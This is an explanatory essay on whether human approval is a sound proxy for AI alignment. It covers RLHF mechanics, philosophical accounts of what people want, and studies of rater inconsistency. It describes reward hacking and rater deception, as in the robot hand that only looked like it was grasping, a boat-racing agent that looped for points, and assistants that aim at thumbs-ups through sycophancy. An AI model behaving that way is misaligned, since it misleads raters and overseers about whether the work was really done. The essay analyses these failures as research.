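# Human approval as a proxy for AI alignment

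## How human ratings are used to train and judge AI systems

Human approval is one of the main signals that developers use to train AI systems and to compare them with one another. A person, called a rater, looks at something a system has produced, such as an answer to a question or a video of a robot moving, and gives an approval rating, which can be a score, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two candidates. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Developers cannot observe what people want directly, but they can easily count approval, so they often read high approval as a sign that a system is aligned. Approval is therefore a proxy, a quantity that developers measure in place of the one they care about, which is called the target.

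Human approval can diverge from the goal it stands in for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on joint work with DeepMind, describes an early and simple case. Researchers tried to teach a robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such surprises, that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. From that viewpoint, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem, though the post gives no figures.

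The raters had answered honestly, and the training algorithm had worked as intended. Understanding why the hand still ended up where it did requires knowing how the algorithm uses a rating.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts by trial and error, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. A video game's score can supply the reward, but nobody knows how to write a good reward formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by using human judgments, since people can often recognise the right behaviour when they see it. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to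 watch, so the researchers collected a modest number of judgments and trained a model to predict the rest.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips that each lasted one to two seconds. A typical pair took them three to five seconds. They could pick a clip, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell, and the researchers dropped the pairs that contractors couldn't judge. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. The written instructions for the simulated robots included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This rule is sensible for getting clean data, but under it a rater on the grasping task would have had no grounds for marking the hand down.

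Next comes the reward model, which is a neural network that takes in a clip or an answer and puts out one number, its reward. The link between rewards and verdicts is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

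The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to turn the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Fitting adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all the comparisons as small as possible. If raters choose A 95 times in 100, the gap between the two rewards widens towards 2.9, and it shrinks to zero if they split evenly.

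Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the model's confidence in any choice at 95%, even when it scores one option far above the other.

Adding 100 to both rewards in the example changes nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that comparisons can fix only relative rewards in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. A high reward therefore means that an output beats the alternatives, but it may still be poor. The formula also explains the robot hand. If a clip of the hand blocking the view wins as many comparisons as a clip of a real grasp, the two get the same reward, and further fitting will not separate them. Moving a hand in front of a camera takes far less motor skill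 than closing it round an object, so it is not very surprising that training produced that behaviour.

In the last stage, the system trains against the reward model, which can score its behaviour at any time and at almost no cost. Christiano and colleagues ran all three stages at once, so while the system trained, people kept comparing its newest clips and the reward model kept updating. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the results could be bizarre. In Pong, one system learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

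The full loop worked well on goals that are easy to see. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, and judged the resulting backflip much less elegant.

Five years later OpenAI applied the method to a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained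 the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

The researchers also had to keep the language model from wandering into odd text that the reward model happened to score highly. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The new model incurs a penalty for an answer that it produces far more readily than the starting model did, and the number β sets the size of the penalty. Even so, the training changed the model a great deal. The contractors preferred the largest of the resulting models, which OpenAI named InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.7 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the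 language model directly on the comparisons, but they still use the same kind of human judgement.

### What different raters see

Human feedback comes from people in very different positions. The InstructGPT contractors were paid annotators. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. But most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer from the text alone what the customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could differ from what the customer intended.

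Paid annotators' ratings also depend on their instructions. During training, OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The same person could therefore correctly approve an answer under one set of instructions and reject it under the other. At one point the contractors also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how someone might later use the text. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions that the contractors could answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content.

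Expert raters can notice problems that other annotators would miss in the same response. A doctor, for example, may catch a wrong dose. Experts cost more, so developers tend to save them for specialised work or for checking other people's ratings. Sometimes the researchers themselves act as the experts, as when Christiano and colleagues supplied all the comparisons for the backflips.

Unlike annotators, users who press a thumbs-up button in a chat product know exactly what they wanted, because they asked for it. But also unlike annotators, they usually see only one answer and know whose product they are using. They rate only when they feel moved to, so the ratings come from a self-selected group. They also tend to rate an answer before acting on it, which favors sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

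Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023, combines some features of both positions. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for the better answer, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site and describe it in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise voting because they saw no way to hold a large and changing public to one grading standard. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, this time giving a number to each model instead of each answer. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from roughly 90,000 users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million votes.

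Arena voters write their own prompts and cannot favour a brand, because the models' names are hidden. However, they get no instructions and typically see little of each model's output before voting, since the early conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Most votes compare two answers, but "both are bad" is an absolute judgment, and the two kinds of vote have followed different trends. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that voters met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A ranking built from comparisons can therefore stay the same even when the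 public's idea of an acceptable answer changes.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings can fall short in reliability or validity, two concepts from measurement theory. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree, and validity is how far the ratings measure what developers mean them to measure. Very unreliable ratings cannot be valid, because ratings that change at random don't measure anything. But reliable ratings can still be invalid. For example, ten people watching the robot hand through the same camera might all report that it is holding the object when it isn't, in which case their ratings would agree perfectly but be worthless as a measure of grasping.

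The two kinds of error need different remedies. A developer can reduce scattered, careless errors by hiring more raters and averaging their ratings. Ten more raters watching through the same camera would have been fooled by the same illusion, so OpenAI changed what the raters could see.

High agreement is therefore weak evidence of validity. Better evidence comes from checking the ratings against a gold label, an independent standard of correctness. In the grasping task, a record of whether the fingers were touching the object could have served as the gold label. Christiano and colleagues had one for most of their other tasks, because the standard robot simulations and games came with their own reward functions. They hid the reward from the system, trained it on human comparisons alone, and then measured how much reward it had earned. On the simulated robots, the system did nearly as well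 with 700 comparisons as it did when trained on the true reward. In one task, with a four-legged robot, human comparisons did clearly better than computer-generated ones that followed the true reward exactly, apparently because the raters had been told to favour a robot that stood upright. Results on the games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

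These are good results for approval, with one qualification. The original reward functions for the robots also penalised large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). A person watching a video cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty before they ran the comparison. That was fair, given their question, but it means they tested approval against a target that no longer included something raters could not see.

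Researchers rarely have a hidden score against which to check human approval of a language model, so Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on separate measures. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so training on approval had mostly improved truthfulness too. The smallest InstructGPT model was the exception. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

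### Other sources of reward

Developers now train AI systems on other signals as well as human ratings. Liu and colleagues still describe the sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard framework, and list two newer sources of reward among its extensions. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers in place of a person, often by applying the developer's written principles. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by matching a maths answer against the known solution or by running code through tests.

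An automatic check comes close to being a gold label when a program can test for what people want. Much of what people want from an assistant can't be tested this way. Liu and colleagues give tone, politeness and creativity as examples of qualities with no single correct response, and for these it is still natural to ask for a comparison between two candidates. AI feedback can provide such comparisons with less human labour, but it still depends indirectly on human judgement. People write the principles, and a judge model trained on human ratings may miss the same things those raters missed.

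## What "what people actually want" can mean, and the argument from approval to alignment

With the robot hand, everyone agreed that the goal was a grasp, and once the researchers could judge depth, they could tell whether they had one. People who use an AI assistant often want several things at once, and an answer can satisfy one want in a way that works against another. Whether approval is a good proxy depends on which want it stands for.

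In an invented case, Dana hears on a Thursday evening that her colleague Tom has presented her analysis to a client as his own. She asks an AI assistant to write Tom an angry email, copying the whole team. The assistant writes a cutting one, and Dana gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. By Friday morning she has calmed down and wishes she had spoken to Tom alone. At lunch she learns that Tom had put her name on the first slide, and she feels much worse.

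### Five possible targets

The simplest target is the verdict that Dana gives now. She pressed the thumbs-up, so by this standard the assistant succeeded. Approval can't mismeasure this target, because the proxy and the target are the same thing. Few people would defend it as the final goal of alignment, but a company that looks only at thumbs-ups pursues it in practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, meaning those inferred from what people choose, are not enough. For example, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or thinking it worth their time.

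A stable preference is one a person would express again on another day, given the same facts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take four marks of a genuine preference from survey research. The person's answers are consistent over time, are consistent under equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. Dana's thumbs-up was not consistent over time, since by Friday morning she would have rejected the draft even though she had learned nothing new. Her stable preference was probably to settle the matter in private.

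A stable preference can also rest on a mistake. If Dana had always believed in calling people out in public, she would have approved of the email on Thursday night and again on Friday morning, and changed her mind only at lunch. Her informed preference, which is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to reflect, was to send no angry email at all.

Dana's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that most accounts of well-being include goods such as health, security, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. The email put at least one of these at risk. A person's interests usually match their informed preferences, but the two can differ. Gabriel follows David Hume in holding that a person can know everything, reason perfectly, and still have aims that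 harm them. If Tom really had stolen the work, a fully informed Dana might choose to send the email knowing she would lose her job over it.

The last target is what Dana asked the system to do. She asked for an angry email and got one. A diplomatic note might have served her interests better, but it would not have been what she asked for. Taking requests too literally also causes trouble. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. The sensible version of this target is therefore what the person meant.

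The nearest established term for this is intent alignment. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about learning from human comparisons, defined it in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do." The word "trying" makes this a claim about the system's aims. An assistant that misread Dana's contacts and addressed the email to a different Tom could still be intent aligned, because it was trying to help. An assistant that wrote exactly the email Dana asked for while aiming only at her thumbs-up would not be. The standard is far more demanding if "want" refers to Dana's informed preference than if it refers to what she had in mind when she typed the request. Only the narrower reading makes intent alignment a separate target from the other four.

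All five targets concern Dana, and none includes the harm to Tom. The last goal on Gabriel's list is values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He prefers this goal partly because theft can be in a person's interest even when they aren't entitled to steal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to ordinary ratings. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, most might say yes. Their answers would be good evidence about what users enjoy, but they would leave out the copyright holders. A system could therefore meet one of the five targets perfectly and still treat other people badly.

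### From choices to idealised preferences

A developer who wants to serve people's informed preferences has to infer them from choices, but choices alone don't determine what those preferences are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain Boltzmann rationality, the model of choice that AI researchers use most often. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. With two options, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reward equal to β times U.

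Suppose that A is worth 1 more than B to Dana and that β is 1. The predicted chance that she picks A is then 0.73. Now suppose that B is worth 1 more than A and that β is −1, so that Dana tends to pick the worse option. The two minus signs cancel, and the prediction is still 0.73. The model therefore predicts the same choices for a person who prefers A and mostly chooses well as for a person who prefers B and mostly chooses badly.

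Nobody thinks that people generally act against their own preferences, but Dana did on Thursday night, and the record of her thumbs-up doesn't show it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even favouring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out the explanation that they generally act against their preferences. To infer preferences from choices, a developer has to add an assumption about when people choose badly.

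The economist John Harsanyi proposed such an assumption in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He accepted that a person's wants are the ultimate standard for what is good for that person, but he saw that people often want things that defeat their deeper aims. So he distinguished the manifest preferences people actually show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, thought as carefully as they could and were in the right frame of mind to choose rationally. He could then say that someone like Dana made a mistake without judging her by anyone else's standard.

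Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. If Dana wanted to humiliate Tom in front of the team, that wish would not count even if she still had it after getting full information and thinking carefully.

The philosopher Peter Railton gave a different account of idealised desire. As Zhuang (2025) summarises it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to desire it. A fully informed Dana already knows about the first slide, so she has no wish to ask Tom what happened, but the actual Dana badly needs to ask him. Copying the informed Dana's own desires would therefore give the actual Dana poor advice. Railton's account gives the right answer because the informed Dana would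 want the actual Dana to want to ask Tom.

### Who sets the ideal conditions, and why they should count

Critics of these theories ask who gets to set the ideal conditions. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and which state of mind is best for choosing, so Harsanyi's list is less neutral than it sounds. If Tom really had taken the credit, the idealised Dana's choice would depend on how that person views her anger. Someone who regards it as a distortion would remove it, and the idealised Dana would probably send nothing. Someone who thinks anger is a fitting response to a colleague who steals work would leave it in, and she may well send the email. Knowing more about the case would not tell us which way to set the conditions.

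Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences raises the same problem more sharply. Sen and Williams argue that no formal test captures what he wanted to exclude. A rule against preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences would exclude envy, but also many ordinary moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that the exclusion rests on a simple moral commitment to goodwill towards others. That commitment is decent, but it comes from the theorist, and the person whose preferences are being judged may not share it.

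The other part of the objection is that, even if everyone agreed on the ideal conditions, it isn't obvious why the result should have authority over the actual person. Sen and Williams point out that a true preference need not be one that anybody has. If people never come to want what they ideally would want, a policy that satisfies their true preferences could leave them all dissatisfied. Yet the approach was originally attractive because it gave people what they wanted. On Thursday night, Dana would have been annoyed to receive a diplomatic note, and hearing that an ideal version of her preferred it would have done little to change that.

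Richard Brandt, another philosopher in this tradition, described the ideal conditions as "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person exposes their desires to as much criticism from facts and logic as possible. In his example, a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles should ask whether he would prefer the job after going through this process. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that Brandt believed the answer would settle what the professor should choose. A sceptic can reply that the professor would have to live in Los Angeles without having been through the process.

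Defenders of idealised preferences have a good answer, at least for mild idealisation. People already give weight to what they would think if they knew more. When Dana hears about the slide, the news changes what she wishes she had done because of things she already cared about, such as being fair to Tom, so she doesn't treat it as a standard imposed on her. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts from the similar idea that a person has a reason to do something when it advances their own ends. He also thought that what is good for someone must be able to attract them to some degree, and that any other view would be "intolerably alienated." Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, reports that many philosophers find some truth in this constraint but disagree about exactly what it requires.

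The answer works less well as the idealisation gets stronger. If the ideal conditions only correct Dana's facts and reasoning, she has good reason to care about the result, but any harmful aims she has will remain. Conditions that also remove malice or self-destructive wishes would catch those aims, but only by adding a standard that she may reject, so the theory can no longer be defended as describing only what she herself wants. This looks like a trade-off that more careful definitions are unlikely to remove.

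In practice, nobody can observe an idealised preference. Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences and know even less about their true ones. A developer can get closer by giving raters more facts and more time, or by asking them again later. But Sen and Williams warn that institutions built to discover true preferences will also form and alter them. If an assistant talks Dana through her anger before drafting anything, it may learn what she would want on reflection, or it may talk her into wanting something else, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which happened.

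### When preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences improve on revealed ones, but they doubt that any kind of preference can be the basic target of alignment. They criticise a cluster of views they call preferentism, which holds that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It also holds that a system is aligned with one person when it satisfies that person's preferences, and with many people when it satisfies their combined preferences.

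Their objection to informed preferences concerns people whose values change for reasons other than learning. Dana, for example, might spend ten years in an office where colleagues routinely take credit for each other's work, and stop minding. She would still know everything she knew before, and her new preference would be no better informed than the old one. An assistant therefore couldn't choose between the two preferences by checking which is better informed. Gabriel raises the same worry by citing Amartya Sen's remark that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up in better circumstances. Such people may sincerely approve of getting very little.

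Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each system with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which people would have to work out and agree on. In their view, a good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what a person values or try to run the person's life. When a user wants to harm someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade the user. In Dana's case, it might write the draft but suggest that she read it again in the morning before copying in the team.

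This proposal departs less from current practice than it may seem to. A paid annotator who judges whether an answer follows instructions is usually making what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a goodness-of-a-kind judgment, rather than expressing a personal wish. Such a judgment assesses how good something is as an example of its kind. A rater can agree that Dana's email is an excellent angry email and still think sending it is a terrible idea. On this view, the reward model learns an approximation of a standard, such as helpfulness, and the ratings are evidence about how that standard applies, so developers who describe RLHF as learning people's preferences have misdescribed it.

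I find it hard to fault this as a description of annotators' work.

Raters may still apply the standard incorrectly, and a system they rate highly may not serve the people who use it.

### The argument in six premises

The inference from approval to alignment is an argument, although developers rarely write it out. Six premises would carry someone from the observation that people approve of a system's outputs to the conclusion that the system does what people want:

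1. Raters hold stable views, so they would give the same verdict again if they had the same information.
2. Developers can combine the verdicts of people who disagree without losing anything important.
3. Raters can see what makes an output good or bad.
4. Raters would stand by their approval later, after reflection and after the consequences have arrived.
5. The link between approval and the target survives when developers train a system to win approval.
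6. The link also survives when the system is more able than the people who rate it.

Ghafouri and colleagues identify a shorter chain of assumptions in RLHF: each rater has a preference about a response, the rating task captures this preference, and combining the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They argue that researchers should check the first two assumptions before working on the third, since there is little point in finding the fairest way to combine answers that aren't preferences. These assumptions roughly correspond to premises 1 and 2. The other four premises are needed because a genuine preference can still rest on a mistake, and because training changes the outputs that people rate.

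Dana's case helps separate several premises that are easy to confuse. Premise 1 failed on Friday morning, when she changed her mind without learning anything new. Premise 3 failed because she couldn't tell from the draft that its accusation was false. If she also missed a promotion six months later because of the email, premise 4 would fail too, even if the accusation had been true.

Premises 5 and 6 concern the system. Suppose that among the first thousand emails an assistant drafts, the ones with the most thumbs-ups tend to be the ones people are glad they sent. A developer then trains the assistant to earn more thumbs-ups, and it learns that angry users reward cutting remarks. The correlation held for the original thousand emails but does not hold for the new ones, so premise 5 has failed. Premise 6 would be doubtful if Dana asked for a legal strategy against her employer and the assistant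 knew far more law than she did. She might be able to judge the plan's tone but not whether it would work.

Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and how much a weak one matters depends on the target:

| Target | Premises needed | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict now | None for a person's own rating; 2 for a group | If a reward model replaces the raters, it predicts their verdicts correctly |
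| A stable preference | 1, 2, 5 and 6 | None |
| An informed preference | All six | None |
| The person's interests | All six | People who know the facts want what is good for them |
| What the person asked for | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Raters know what the user meant |

The argument doesn't need premise 2 when a developer serves one person using only that person's ratings. If "what people actually want" means their stable preferences, the argument doesn't need premise 3 either, because a rater who overlooks the same error every time has a stable preference for the wrong answer. It does need premises 5 and 6, because a system could learn to earn approval that the same person would withdraw the next day.

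The argument from approval to alignment needs all of its premises if alignment means satisfying people's informed preferences, which is what people most often mean when they call a system aligned. If alignment means serving people's interests, the argument needs one more assumption, and Hume's point about harmful aims and Sen's remark about deprivation both give reasons to doubt that assumption.

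Of the more demanding targets, only what the person asked for doesn't need premise 4. Dana regrets the email, but she would still agree that it was what she had requested. Raters may also agree more easily on this target, because whether an email is angry and addresses the right person is a narrower question than whether Dana should send it. But an annotator who didn't write the request has to guess what the user meant, as the InstructGPT contractors did.

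Intent alignment in Christiano's sense requires more than the table shows. Suppose one assistant writes Dana's email because it is trying to carry out her request, and another writes an identical email because it is trying to get a thumbs-up. Dana will give both emails the same rating. The assistants may behave very differently when a false claim would please her more than a true one, but her rating of this email can't reveal that. To infer what a system is trying to do from approval of its output, a developer needs evidence from situations in which the two aims would lead to different behaviour.

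## Whether raters hold stable preferences

Premise 1 holds only if raters seldom change their minds as Dana did on Friday morning. Developers could test this by showing raters answers they have already judged and checking whether they give the same verdict. They rarely do, because rating an old answer again costs as much as rating a new one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small studies and from data collected for other reasons.

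### What can lie behind a rating

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions months apart. On several issues the two sets of answers were barely correlated, which suggested that many respondents had no real opinion. People give such answers, which researchers call non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Christiano and colleagues probably kept some non-attitudes out of their data by dropping the robot clips that contractors said they couldn't judge.

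The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that many preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but set a higher price on the one they had turned down. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. A constructed preference still carries some information, because the considerations are the person's own, but a different question might have brought different considerations to mind.

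Some ratings are artefacts of the rating process. For example, a rater might misread the scale or click without reading the answer. The other ratings reflect genuine preferences, which can be strong or weak.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests to distinguish genuine preferences from other responses. If a rater's scores for an identical item swing widely from day to day, and people have little reason to care about the item, the researchers suspect a non-attitude. If the scores change when only the wording changes, they suspect a constructed preference. Swapping the order of two answers can expose a rater who always picks the one on the left, and a high score for an obviously broken answer suggests that the rater didn't read it. A genuine preference should pass all these tests. The tests overlap because someone who answers at random will fail every one, so researchers also have to judge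 whether the content is something people would have a preference about.

Consistency tests also miss raters who steadily apply a different standard from the one the developer intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each could give the same ratings when asked again.

Failing a test of stability isn't always serious. A rater who picks answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry formula already treats choices as probabilistic. Collecting more ratings averages out random variation, but not variation that depends on the wording or the page layout, and a reward model can learn to reward the wording.

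### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered facts about them, provides the most direct test of whether pairwise choices are stable. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

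Raters with fairly stable preferences could still produce these figures. Suppose a rater leans towards one answer in each pair and picks it with probability p on each occasion. The chance of making the same pick twice is p² + (1 − p)², since the rater can choose the favoured answer both times or the other one both times. If p is 0.8, this is 68%, so raters who follow their own leaning four times out of five would produce the retest result. If five such raters leaned the same way, their majority vote would match that leaning about 94% of the time. The study also counted a change to "about the same" as a disagreement, so the raters may have been somewhat steadier than this. But it retested only ten people, so the numbers are rough.

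Pooled ratings can be very steady even when individual ratings vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, split its human ratings into random halves many times and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But both halves came from the same study and interface, so they would still have agreed if the layout had pushed everyone in one direction.

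Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency on a larger scale in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers during their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. The researchers used software that compares texts by meaning to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

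### Whether similar prompts deserve equal ratings

The PRISM figure is the weaker of the two. The researchers matched prompts, and two answers to the same prompt can deserve very different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs they examined more closely, only 65 had the same answer both times. The overall rate is also unclear, because the main analysis reports inconsistency in 20% of 683 pairs and an appendix reports 55% of nearly 44,000 at the same similarity threshold.

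Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases. In one, an annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the breakdown can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also report that every conflict over a greeting or similar pleasantry was a non-attitude, but this is largely a result of their using that label when they couldn't think of a preference someone might hold.

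*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents a different problem, because two similar prompts in its dataset may differ in harm by design. In the study, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts. To build the set, the researchers had a language model write eleven versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of several thousand starting prompts. They then selected at most two versions of any one prompt.

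Seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity test. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs should get different ratings. In one pair, both prompts ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, but only one adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. A rater who scores the two differently is responding to a real difference between them. The breakdown in the paper's appendix implies that more than 100 of the 240 inconsistencies in PluriHarms were differences of this kind, in the direction the researchers expected.

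The other three pairs give a better estimate. The researchers judged each pair to be the same request in different words, yet an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, which one annotator scored 100 and 0. The two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, since annotators as a group rated one 15 points more harmful than the other. Roughly one rating in six seems to depend heavily on wording, and the share is higher where people have to judge how dangerous a request is.

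### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, and shifts average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. If so, a developer's estimate of what people find harmful would depend heavily on which raters it trusted.

For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, by grouping the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculating how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in the same annotator's ratings of random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Most annotators had ratios below 1, which is mildly reassuring.

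Both headline figures suggest a larger effect than the details support. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one moves the overall average by about half as much. For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Using only the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, while using only the inconsistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

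The ratio also may not measure inconsistency. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about children 95, while another rates a mild one 20 and an appalling one 95. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, so that person looks less consistent but may be reading more carefully. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings on average. A developer who removed the "inconsistent" ones might lose people who make finer distinctions.

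Planned repeats would avoid most of these difficulties. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The repeats would catch people who answer at random, but couldn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring.

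### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, they saw their selected answer on a new page and had to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

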